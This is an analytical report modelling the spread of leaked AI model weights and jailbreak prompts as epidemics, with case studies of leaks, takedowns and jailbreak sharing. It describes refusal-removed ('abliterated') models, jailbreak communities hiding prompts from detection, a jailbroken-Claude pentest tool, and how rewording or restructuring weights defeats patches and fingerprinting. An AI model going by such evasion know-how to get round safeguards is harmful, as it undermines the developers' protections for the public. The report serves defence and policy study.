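Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 on 15 April 2024 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Eleven days after the release, ethanc8 (2024) listed surviving copies of the team's models in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* and asked anyone with others on a hard disk to upload them.

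In July 2026, one re-upload of the larger model, alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still public and showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Microsoft had released the model under a licence that allows redistribution, so its survival is a poor guide to how long a stolen file would stay up.

These cases all date from 2022 to 2024. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved access to hosted models and leaked source code rather than weights. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that a group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model that Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. Anthropic can cut off such access, but no developer can do this to someone who has the weights file. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) records two more incidents. Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities,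 and it accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool. The Decoder reported that GitHub users cloned that code more than 8,000 times, but source code is far smaller than a large model's weights and much easier to share. A weight leak in these years could also have gone unreported, since the company might not have known about it or might not have disclosed it.

### Compressed, altered and merged copies

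Many later copies differed from the file that first circulated. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes the file smaller but somewhat reduces the model's quality. Fine-tuning trains a model further, and merging combines the weights of several models, or of one model with itself.

Miqu went through all three. The leaked file was already quantised, and users converted it back to a format suitable for further training, then fine-tuned it. The model in *miqu 1 103b GGUF* consists of three overlapping blocks of 40 layers from miqu, stacked to make 120 layers and then compressed again. Its page, which was still public in August 2026, describes miqu as a leaked model and recommends Mistral's newer official models instead.

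Copies of WizardLM 2 spread in similar ways. One user uploaded at least nine compressed versions of the smaller model, according to a listing by the security company Protect AI. Another re-upload, by amazingvince, had an altered name, *Not-WizardLM-2-7B*, and emsi put a compressed copy of the larger model on a different hosting service (*WizardLM 2*). Thirty-eight days after Microsoft's release, someone published a version with refusals removed, which Featherless lists as *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024).

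Abliterated models, whose weights have been edited so that they stop refusing requests, have become common. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of them in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). If the two counts are about two years apart, the number has doubled roughly every seven months.

Abliteration is only one way to remove refusals, so counts that include other methods are higher. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found over 11,000 uncensored models by tracing links between models and their training datasets. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 repositories of open models with modified safeguards.

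These counts mostly cover models that developers released on purpose. They show that thousands of altered versions can accumulate in public, but they aren't evidence that models spread in chains from one user to the next, because a thousand people could each download the original from its developer, alter it and upload the result.

The site's records often don't show which of these happened. Hugging Face held 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, and *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of its models list no parent. Researchers can often infer the parent from the weights, because traces of it survive fine-tuning, merging and compression. *modelDNA* can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Alterations can therefore help tracers, much as mutations in a virus do. But identifying a model's parent may not reveal which address or person supplied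 the file.

### How concentrated are downloads?

*Economies of Open Intelligence* analyses the complete weekly download history of Hugging Face from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download of each model per user per day. The researchers selected the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in total. These were about 0.15% of the 1.88 million models on the site but received 49.6% of all downloads.

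People sometimes download models from pages other than the developer's own. In the most recent year, three organisations that mainly convert other people's models into more efficient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads. Quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads among popular models in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. The most popular copy of a leaked model could therefore be a converted version, and someone tracking only the original upload would miss most of the downloads.

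If downloads were spread as unevenly across copies of one leak as they are across different models, a few addresses would serve most downloaders. The study cannot confirm this because it compares different models, not copies of the same model. It also leaves out models that were no longer public when the researchers collected their data, so it is least informative about leaks that hosts removed.

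A model's downloads can also grow very quickly. In May 2026, a repository that imitated an OpenAI release but contained malware reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. It recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours before the site removed it. If those downloads had grown exponentially from a single one, they would have doubled about once an hour. A takedown team that took a day to respond would have acted only after those 244,000 downloads.

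The count almost certainly does not represent 244,000 people. In the original report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), HiddenLayer concluded that someone had inflated the numbers to make the repository look legitimate. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked computer-generated. This evidence concerns only likes, and HiddenLayer did not estimate how many downloads were real. The public counter is also less precise than the deduplicated data in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The case does show that a new upload can reach the top of the hub's list within 18 hours, and real users are likely to find it there.

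The same malware operation also shows how new copies can appear without any spread between users. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly identical malicious code, all uploaded by one account on 24 April. An epidemic model that treated each repository as a new case would give a misleadingly high R0 based on one account's uploads.

### Who can store a copy, and who can use it?

Presser recorded that the complete set of LLaMA models came to 235 GB, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. At first, very few people could run the largest of the four models, because the usual setup needed eight expensive data-centre processors. Within two days of the torrent, a user had compressed that model enough to run on one such processor, rented for $1.50 an hour.

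The smallest model reached ordinary computers almost as quickly. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quotes a user who had it running on 4 March in about 22 GB of video memory. A week later, Willison (2023) ran a compressed 4 GB version on a laptop. The next day, somebody got it working on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, according to Willison's *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* (2023).

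Compression therefore made the susceptible group larger during the outbreak, whereas in the SIR equations that group, S, can only shrink. Someone without a suitable computer on 3 March could have become a potential downloader by 12 March, even though the original file had not changed.

A smaller file is also easier to pass on. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, sending someone the full 235 GB takes about 26 hours, but sending 4 GB takes less than half an hour. Presser named data-transfer fees as one of the main obstacles to distributing large models, and both the free storage service and torrents remove that obstacle.

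Current models can be much larger. Kimi K2, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* mentions as a popular open model, has a trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up 500 GB, which fits on a single drive but is far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most downloads are of much smaller models. In 2025, the average downloaded model had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had 406 million. A very large leaked model might therefore attract fewer downloaders than LLaMA did, though anyone with a spare drive could still hold a copy.

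People without the hardware to run a model can sometimes use one that someone else runs. OctoAI, a company that hosted open models for customers, put WizardLM 2 online at almost the same time as Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's customers never had the weights, so in an epidemic model they would not count as holders or as infectious, though anyone worried about misuse would still count them as users. Shutting down such a service would cut off all its customers at once.

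### Which SIR assumptions hold?

The equations allow infection only through contact with an existing case. In the LLaMA leak, the visible chain was short. Meta's file reached the leaker, the leaker's link reached Presser, and Presser's mirror supplied perhaps thousands of people. That last step was a broadcast, like most link sharing on Twitter. Longer chains may have existed in private without leaving a public record, but these four histories can be explained without them.

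The assumption that all holders of a copy are equally infectious also fails. One mirror may have supplied thousands of people, most of whom presumably never posted their own copy. The earlier takedown example assumed that one downloader in 500 would post one. At that rate, the surviving WizardLM 2 page would lead to about 20 new public copies a month. The true figure is probably much lower, since the file is already easy to find.

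The rates were not constant either. Interest in LLaMA and WizardLM 2 was intense within hours, yet the WizardLM 2 page was still getting about 330 downloads a day more than two years later. If demand had fallen exponentially with an average wait of a few days, as in the torrents that Guo and colleagues studied, it would have been close to zero after two months. Some of the later downloads may be automated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that automated programs keep fetching old models that hardly anyone uses, so its main analysis excludes downloads of models more than a year old.

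People can also lose interest without ever getting the file, and the equations do not allow for this. Presser recalled that people called GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, dangerous in 2019, and that nobody really cared about it four years later. A better official model can also reduce demand for a leaked one, but it would not reduce it much if the leaked model could do something that its developer deliberately kept out of the official one.

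The SIR model assumes that removing a case has no effect on how readily the others transmit. This was the assumption that failed most clearly, because removing a copy of the weights sometimes led to new ones. Presser made the LLaMA mirror because Meta had closed the link. NovelAI users asked for backups when links began to fail, and the appeal for copies of WizardLM came after its deletion.

This weakens takedown, as in the earlier example where a quarter of uploaders put the file back. If each removal prompts an average of ρ new public copies, from the same uploader or from other holders, the number of public copies falls only when the removal rate is above r/(1 − ρ), where r is the growth rate without takedown. In the worked example, the required rate doubles from 0.3 to 0.6 per day if every second removal prompts a new copy. If every removal prompts one, no rate is enough. The three cases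 probably overstate ρ, because a removal that prompted no new copies would have left no such record.

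## How much of a leak can takedown find and remove?

A takedown team can remove only the copies it finds, and some ways of copying leave much better records than others. When someone copies a project with the host's copying button, the host records where the copy came from, but outsiders have nothing to look up when someone saves the file to a private disk. The table sorts copies of a leaked file by how a team could trace them.

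| Copies | How to find them | Cost per copy | What defeats the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded copies on one host | The host's own list | Almost nothing | Uploading the file as a new project |
| Identical files under any name | Comparing hashes | Almost nothing, if the host helps | Any change to the file |
| Altered files | Comparing samples of the weights | About two minutes of computer time | Major restructuring, or training a new model to imitate the leaked one |
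| Copies shared by torrent | Listing network addresses | Little to list an address, a legal request to name its user | Hidden addresses, and users who have already left |
| Private disks | No method | | |

### Copies that the host has already linked

On GitHub, a fork is a copy of a repository under another user's account. GitHub links each fork to the original and calls the whole group a network. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* covers copyright owners' removal requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law. GitHub normally leaves forks online when it disables the original, because the forks' owners may have changed them or may have a right to use them. But it may disable a whole network of more than 100 repositories at once if the copyright owner swears that they have reviewed a representative number of forks and believe that all or most infringe as much as the original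 does.

GitHub applied this rule to Leonida, an unofficial project for running Grand Theft Auto VI on PCs. The project opened on 21 November 2026. Three days later, GitHub published a notice from the game's publisher, Take-Two, and disabled 3,007 repositories, according to Output Lag's *GTA 6's unofficial PC port lasted three days* (2026). A notice the same month about Wand-Enhancer, which unlocks paid features in a gaming app, named only four files but covered a network of about 102,000 repositories. The largest earlier case that Van der Sar could find covered 9,225 repositories (*Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*).

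When one notice covers a whole network, the owner's work hardly grows with the number of copies. GitHub processed 2,661 notices in 2025, affecting 47,228 repositories, or about 18 per notice. Two months accounted for nearly half of those repositories, and TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* attributes this to a few complaints about projects with many forks. For recorded copies like these, a limit on how many notices a team can send does not create the tipping point described earlier.

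The large totals are weak evidence of how much spread these notices prevented. A fork can be identical to the original, and GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026) notes that the count does not show how many people used the software. Wand-Enhancer's instructions told users to build the program in their own fork, which probably explains the size of its network. Fork counts also miss people who never made a fork. Free Press Journal's *GTA 6 Unofficial PC Version Taken Down* reports that Leonida's Discord server had nearly 180,000 members, or about 60 for every repository.

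Leonida also required users to supply the game files themselves. Take-Two said that a stolen copy of the game had begun circulating the day before the project opened. Disabling the repositories would not have removed that copy.

Meta had the same problem with LLaMA. On 20 March 2023, 17 days after the torrent appeared, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about a repository for distributing the model, and GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories. By then, CyberScoop had reported that the weights were available through several torrents. GitHub had no control over those.

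Recorded links would help less on Hugging Face, where people are more likely to put weights, because most models there list no parent. A team that relied on these links would miss most copies even if people who upload leaked models declared their source as often as everyone else.

### Identical files under new names

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, different files practically never do. A host can therefore check each upload's hash against a list of hashes of banned files with very little computation, even if the uploader has renamed the file. If the host checks before publishing, a matching copy never becomes public.

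The Civitai case shows how useful hashes could be. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors. People had used many of these models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 of the models, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The users organised the re-uploading on Discord and shared software that uploaded models in batches.

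The new pages had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for the person's name on Hugging Face found nothing. Users went to a separate website, where they could enter a model's old name, address or hash and get a link to the new copy. The reporter found the re-uploads the same way, using a list of deleted models that two University of Zurich researchers had compiled. The list included the hashes, so Hugging Face could have used them to search for every unaltered copy.

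A public copy is of little use unless strangers can find it, and a tracer can usually find it the same way. Watching the archive's website would probably have worked better than searching Hugging Face for suspicious names. This approach doesn't work for copies that people share only in closed groups.

A hash matches only exact copies of a file, so it no longer works once someone quantises, fine-tunes or merges the model, or saves the weights in another format. Since many people download converted versions, a list with only the original file's hash could miss a large share of a leaked model's downloads. The team can add the hash of each altered version, but only after someone finds that version.

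### Altered files

A tracer can recognise an altered copy by comparing its weights with those of the original. *modelDNA* reads small samples from the same positions in every model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB, which takes about two minutes. In one test, a compressed copy had a similarity of 0.998 to its parent and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. On a benchmark of real models, the tool identified the correct parent in all 13 scored cases and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

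*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes mapping how all the models on a site like Hugging Face are related as infeasible for now, because it would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models. But a team looking for one leaked model only has to compare each upload with that model. At two minutes per comparison, checking all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face would take one computer 11 years, or 100 computers about 40 days. Seven computers could keep up with 5,000 new models a day.

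False alarms might be a bigger burden than the computing. Finding no errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. Even at 1%, 5,000 uploads a day would produce 50 false alarms, which would take one person five hours to check at six minutes each.

Another method compares how models behave internally as they run. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives each model pairs of slightly different prompts and records how its attention (which words it draws on as it processes the text) shifts. With 60 such probes, models derived from the same original had similarities above 0.98, while unrelated families scored below 0.22. This presumably takes more computation per upload than reading samples, since it requires running every model.

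Some changes to a model defeat these tools even when nobody is trying to hide anything. *modelDNA* cannot match models with different numbers of layers, and it reported no match for a model that had been extended from 32 layers to 48. It would probably miss the 120-layer version of miqu for the same reason. Deliberately rearranging the weights can defeat three of its four kinds of comparison. Casper and colleagues add that common modifications can make watermarks undetectable, including watermarks meant to show which model produced a text.

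Comparing weights cannot identify a distilled model, which is trained to imitate the leaked model's answers, because the two share no weights. Comparison also requires the weights themselves, so outsiders cannot use it when a company runs a leaked model on its own servers and sells access to it.

### Torrents and private disks

Torrent software has to learn other users' network addresses to exchange pieces of a file with them, so a tracer can easily join the torrent and list those addresses. But many people may share one address, and a user can hide theirs behind a VPN, a service that relays internet traffic. The tracer generally needs the internet provider's records to identify the person using an address, and getting them usually means going to court.

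Identifying people on chat services can take a court order too. In August 2026, a New York court let Take-Two subpoena Discord over users Take-Two accused of spreading earlier leaks of its game (Parreno, 2026, *Cyberleek Down*). Meanwhile, the site that had published the leaks was making mirrors.

A tracer also has to start early, because people in the torrents that Guo and colleagues studied typically left within hours of finishing their download. A tracer who joined after three days would miss most of the people who had already downloaded the file.

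Even a complete list of addresses would not allow a takedown, because there is no single host to remove the file from. A website can delete its link to the torrent, which makes the torrent harder for newcomers to find, but people who are already connected can keep sharing the file.

Tracers can't see private copies. A developer may know some of the holders, such as customers with early access, and can ask them to delete the file, but can't check that they have done so.

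### How long removal takes

GitHub's public archive of notices makes it possible to separate the time a host takes to act from the time an owner takes to complain. One well-documented case is Movix, a pirate streaming site whose source code is on GitHub. Van der Sar, in *Pirate Site Movix's Source Code Survives Four Rounds of GitHub Takedowns*, lists four notices from the French anti-piracy group ALPA in 2026:

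| Date of notice | Target | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | First repository | Same day |
| 14 April | Second repository, same account | Same day |
| 22 September | New repository, new account | Next day |
| 12 November | 38 forks of that repository | Next day, for the forks that Van der Sar checked |

The repository that ALPA reported in September had been online for about 140 days, since early May, and GitHub took only one of those days to remove it. The forks stayed up for another seven weeks because ALPA had not listed them in its September notice. Much of the delay came before anyone reported the material, as on the social media platforms that Truong and colleagues studied.

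Less than a day after the September block, another new account published the code again, and that copy was still online in mid-November. In the seven months from the April block to mid-November, the code was missing from GitHub for at most about three weeks. ALPA had asked GitHub in April to ban the original uploader, but the account remained active and, according to GitHub's records, contributed updates to the newest copy.

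Other owners complained much sooner. Take-Two sent its notice three days after Leonida opened, and Meta sent its notice 17 days after the LLaMA torrent appeared. A developer would probably act at least as fast as Take-Two if it noticed that its newest model had leaked.

When a host is slow or unwilling, even a prompt complaint may achieve little. More than a week after 404 Media's report, the Civitai models were still on Hugging Face. Transformer, in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, then sent the company the addresses of models it had found. Hugging Face removed some, left others up, and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Some re-uploaded models stayed online for nearly five months despite several requests, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Unclear rules may have caused part of the delay. Transformer considered the models a clear breach of Hugging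 Face's policy, but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly banned models of real people. A copyright notice about stolen weights might get a faster response.

One host that refuses to cooperate can undo removals everywhere else. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined models that 4chan users shared for making fake nude images. It found that 98.7% of the links led to a single archive for models that other hosts had removed. Of the models in that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available to download. A model that disappeared completely would not be in the archive, so the 63% is not the share of takedowns that fail. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief spike in 4chan posts about such tools two months after the Civitai ban, which is some evidence that the ban moved sharing elsewhere.

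These cases give a rough idea of ρ, the average number of new public copies that each removal prompts. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models and users re-uploaded about 5,000, so ρ was about 0.1 if each came back once. That raises the removal rate needed to contain a leak by only 11%. With Movix, a new main repository followed each of the three that GitHub blocked, so ρ was near one, where no removal rate is enough. One persistent uploader apparently caused this. A popular leaked model would probably attract at least one such uploader, though that person might not replace every copy.

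### What fast removal costs other people

A fast takedown can badly miss its target, as Anthropic's response to the Claude Code leak shows. Anthropic accidentally released the coding tool's source code in March 2026, and copies appeared across GitHub within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). After Anthropic sent a takedown notice, GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories.

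TechDefused reports that the repository named in the notice was in the same fork network as Anthropic's own public repository, so the removal also affected people who had lawfully forked the public one. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), one developer lost a fork that contained only a proposed edit and no leaked code. APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* records that Anthropic then narrowed the notice to one repository and 96 forks. Those 97 were about 1.2% of the repositories that GitHub had disabled.

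*Claude Code Leak*, from heise online, describes the appearance of Claw-Code, a rewrite of the program in another language. Even the broad version could not have stopped it. A rewrite contains none of the original text, so hashes cannot find it, and the owner has a weaker copyright claim. The nearest equivalent for weights is a distilled model.

In 2024, users contested or owners retracted only 41 of more than 2,000 takedown notices to GitHub, according to official figures reported in TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*. This is weak evidence that mistakes are rare, because contesting a notice takes effort and carries legal risk. If a user objects, GitHub restores the material in 10 to 14 days unless the owner sues. Someone who has lost a fork they rarely used may not bother to object.

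*GTA 6 and the Weaponization of Copyright* (Mubelotix, 2026) describes the loss of such a fork, a copy of another project for running Take-Two's game on PCs. Mubelotix had never changed or run the code. GitHub removed about 10,100 repositories in just over a week in response to four Take-Two notices, including the one against Leonida. Mubelotix objects that the notice did not identify any file in the fork that contained the publisher's code. GitHub found too little information to support Take-Two's claim that the project circumvented copy protection, but it accepted other copyright claims in the same notice.

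GitHub can act on an ordinary copyright notice within a day because it checks only that the notice meets the legal requirements and leaves the merits to the two parties. But when a claim is about circumventing copy protection, engineers and lawyers review it, GitHub contacts the repository's owner before disabling anything, and the material stays up if the case is doubtful. GitHub received 645 such claims in 2025. It would be hard to review thousands of suspected copies of a leaked model this way while their number was doubling every day.

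The amount of checking could depend on the evidence. An exact hash match is reliable enough for automatic removal, as long as the right file is on the list. A match between weights, or a claim about a whole network, needs human review. For uncertain matches, a host could hide the upload during the review, which would stop new downloads and make a lawful upload unavailable for hours instead of two weeks.

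The law may also limit what a developer can demand. The DMCA process covers only copyright, and people have disputed whether copyright protects model weights, because an automated training process produces them. If copyright does not protect weights, developers would have to rely on other laws or on each host's own rules. A host outside the United States may ignore a notice under US law.

### Plausible ranges for leaked weights

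The ranges below are rough estimates for a leak of model weights, extrapolated from these cases, most of which involved source code or small image models. The percentages are judgements, not measurements.

| Public copies | Time from appearance to removal | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded forks on a cooperative host | 1 to 4 days if the owner is watching, months if not | 90–100% |
| Identical files, host checks every upload | Minutes | Nearly 100% |
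| Identical files, host waits for reports | Days to 5 months | 30–80% |
| Altered files, host checks every upload | Hours to days | 50–90% |
| Altered files, host waits for reports | Weeks to never | 10–50% |
| Torrents and uncooperative hosts | Usually never | Close to 0% |

The share of public copies that takedown removes depends heavily on where the copies are. If hosts that check every upload have 80% of the public copies and remove 90% of those, takedown removes 72% of all public copies. If they have 40% and remove half of those, it removes 20%.

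Both figures exclude private copies. In the earlier takedown example, about 2,000 people got the weights from five public copies. Removing all five would eliminate about 0.25% of all copies.

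## Do jailbreak prompts spread from user to user, and does patching stop them?

A jailbreak is often short enough to retype or explain to a friend, so deleting a post does little to stop people who have already read it from using or sharing the jailbreak. But the provider of a hosted model can patch the model against it, which the owner of leaked weights cannot do. How much more a provider has to do depends partly on whether users get jailbreaks from one another or work them out themselves.

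### Jailbreak prompts posted in 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. They searched three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They counted 1,405 prompts as jailbreaks because users had labelled them that way or posted them somewhere meant for jailbreaks. The counts for the 14 sources add up to exactly that total, so a prompt that appeared in two of them was probably counted twice. Counting repeats is useful for an epidemic model because each repost is a new case.

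The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 posted only one. Another 28 accounts stayed active for more than 100 days and posted an average of nine each, together about 18% of the total. The most active account shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to new models.

Shen and colleagues also grouped prompts with similar text into 131 clusters, which they call communities. About nine in ten clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and the prompts in each of these came from two accounts over 42 days on average. The prompts in each larger cluster came from an average of 24 accounts and seven sources over 208 days.

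The clusters are good evidence of copying, because the average jailbreak was about 400 words long and two people are unlikely to write nearly the same 400 words independently. The prompts also seem to have passed through more than one person. Adding up the accounts for each source gives 838, only 35 more than the 803 distinct accounts, so at most 35 accounts posted jailbreaks in more than one source. When a cluster reached seven sources, then, mostly different people must have spread it, unless the same people were using several accounts.

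However, most people who saw these prompts probably never posted one. The Reddit forum devoted to ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts, or 1.4%, posted a jailbreak that the researchers could extract. This looks more like broadcast spread, in which a few people post and many read. Spread could still grow, because a post with 1,000 readers leads to another post if just one of them reshares it.

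Sharing became more centralised during the year. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord accounted for at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites accounted for more than 75%. People also began to offer jailbreaks together with a model on these sites, so that visitors could use them directly. Removing prompts from one popular site would affect many more users than deleting a post in a small chat group.

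The data do not record who copied from whom, how many people read each prompt or how many used it. If similar prompts appear in January, February and March, whoever posted the March prompt may have copied either earlier one. If the March prompt contains changes that first appeared in February, it probably descends from the February version. Researchers could use such changes to reconstruct family trees of prompts, as epidemiologists do with mutations, but the trees would leave out everyone who used a prompt without posting it.

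### How long a jailbreak stays out of sight

Jailbreaks typically appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. The oldest large cluster appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. A provider that monitored Reddit and Discord could therefore have had weeks to respond before jailbreaks reached a wider public.

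Some groups deliberately made their jailbreaks harder to detect. One cluster of prompts that began on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found users in the discussions asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. This secrecy raises what Fraser and colleagues call θ, the share of transmission that happens before anyone can detect it, but it also limits transmission outside the group. Shen and colleagues covered only servers they could find through a public directory, so they probably missed the most secretive groups.

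### Jailbreaks for sale, and jailbreaks that finders keep private

By 2026, at least one seller was offering a jailbreak as part of a commercial product. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports research by the security company Cato Networks on a seller who uses the name Trim. Trim posted a jailbreak tutorial on a Russian-language forum on 31 March, then returned on 21 June with a tool that used jailbroken Claude models to look for weaknesses in websites. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers.

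Readers of the tutorial could pass it on, but customers of the tool may never have seen the prompt inside it. They would then be users who cannot infect anyone, like the customers of OctoAI, which hosted WizardLM 2. The report is evidence that such services exist, but it does not show how many customers Trim had, so it is not evidence that these services have replaced free sharing.

Other people who find jailbreaks tell only the provider. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that he received only an automated reply. They also report that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI explicitly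 excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but finders must sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission, even after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this drives some finders to publish instead of reporting. The agreements also slow the response at other companies, because they do not clearly allow finders to warn a company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model allows finders to warn other companies and, after coordinating the timing, to publish.

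Money does not always persuade people who find a jailbreak to keep it private. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it also announced a $500,000 challenge to find new risks in them. Dataconomy (2025) reported that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, instead announced a jailbreak on X on 6 August. In an epidemic model, someone who reports a jailbreak only to the provider causes no new cases, while someone who posts it to a large following can cause thousands in a day.

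### A patch is both a vaccine and a cure

In the SIR model, infectious users recover one at a time. Vaccination protects susceptible people but generally does not cure those already infected. A patch protects users who have never seen the jailbreak and also makes it useless to those who already have it, and the provider does not need to identify either group. Patching takes the same work for ten users as for ten million, so the tipping point that limits a takedown team does not apply.

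| Measure | Closest counterpart in an epidemic | Whom it affects | Does someone have to find each case? | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a post | Isolating one case | Later readers of that post | Yes | Reposts and private groups |
| Banning an account | Isolating one case | One user | Yes | A new or borrowed account |
| Patching the model | Vaccinating and curing everyone | All users of that hosted model | No | Variants, other models and downloaded weights |
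| Withdrawing the model | A complete lockdown | All users of that hosted model | No | Other models and downloaded weights |

If a patch blocks a fraction e of attempts, and people share the jailbreak proportionally less often, the reproduction number falls from R0 to R0 × (1 − e). With an R0 of 2.5, the patch has to block more than 60% of attempts to bring this number below 1, the same as the immunity threshold. Blocking 99% would be enough for any R0 below 100.

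A patch that fails 1% of the time may fail for anyone who keeps trying, unlike a vaccine that fails for 1% of people, which still protects the other 99%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That person would also leave dozens of blocked requests in the provider's records, so a patch works better when someone watches for repeated attempts.

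Patches can have side effects too. Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They asked it 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred it from answering, five times each. The table shows how many it answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
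| 6 November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

In November, the model answered prohibited questions much less often with the average jailbreak than without one. It answered many without a jailbreak because the rules also covered subjects such as legal advice and political lobbying. It even refused to add one and one when the question came with a jailbreak that no longer worked. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks themselves.

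If people shared jailbreaks in proportion to how well they worked, the drop from 69% to 10% would reduce an R0 of 2.5 to about 0.4. But people can choose the best jailbreak available. If sharing depended on how well the best jailbreak worked on each version, R0 would fall only to 1.2, and sharing would continue to grow. The researchers also tested 129 jailbreaks from smaller clusters, and three still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version. A provider therefore has to find and block the rare jailbreaks that still work, even if hardly anyone is sharing them yet.

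The tests do not show that patching stopped people from sharing any particular jailbreak. Posts from the oldest large cluster stopped after 11 October 2023, and the researchers suggest repeated patching as a possible reason. But the jailbreaks had still worked on the June version, and the November version came out almost four weeks after the posts stopped. OpenAI may have changed the public ChatGPT website before it released the November version. Users could also have lost interest, as spreaders do in the rumour model.

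### What a patch cannot reach

Small changes to a jailbreak can undo much of a patch's effect. When Shen and colleagues automatically reworded the jailbreaks, the best success rate on the November version rose from 48% to 86%, which would put R0 back at about 2.1 in the same rough calculation. On average, they needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original. Influenza similarly changes enough that last year's vaccine may work poorly, but jailbreak users can change the prompt on purpose and see at once whether it works.

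Shared jailbreaks also became longer over the year, and their length peaked in June, September and November, when OpenAI introduced updated models. This is consistent with users adapting to patches, though a general trend towards longer prompts could explain part of it.

A broader filter can catch more variants, but it also blocks more legitimate requests. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Willison quoted an argument that the prompts behind the reported technique were ordinary requests to find and fix bugs, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at security work. If so, the provider has to choose how much legitimate use to give up, whichever patch it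 uses.

A patch also protects only the model that receives it. The jailbreaks from 2023 were mostly written for ChatGPT, yet the best ones worked at least 91% of the time on each of four models from other developers. The CERT Coordination Center's notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described two jailbreaks that affected services from several companies, and each company had to fix its own service. Users can switch services in the meantime, and Trim's tutorial recommended other developers' models for requests that Claude still refused.

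People who have downloaded weights can ignore a patch, so a jailbreak that a provider has patched can still work on weights from years earlier. In an epidemic model, these users never enter the removed group. Many of them would not need a jailbreak, since thousands of public models have already had their refusals removed.

### How long does a patch take?

The 2023 record suggests that fixes could take many months. The oldest large cluster had been public for 302 days when OpenAI released the November version. One of the five jailbreaks that worked best on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been online for more than 240 days. These figures don't show how long OpenAI had known about the prompts.

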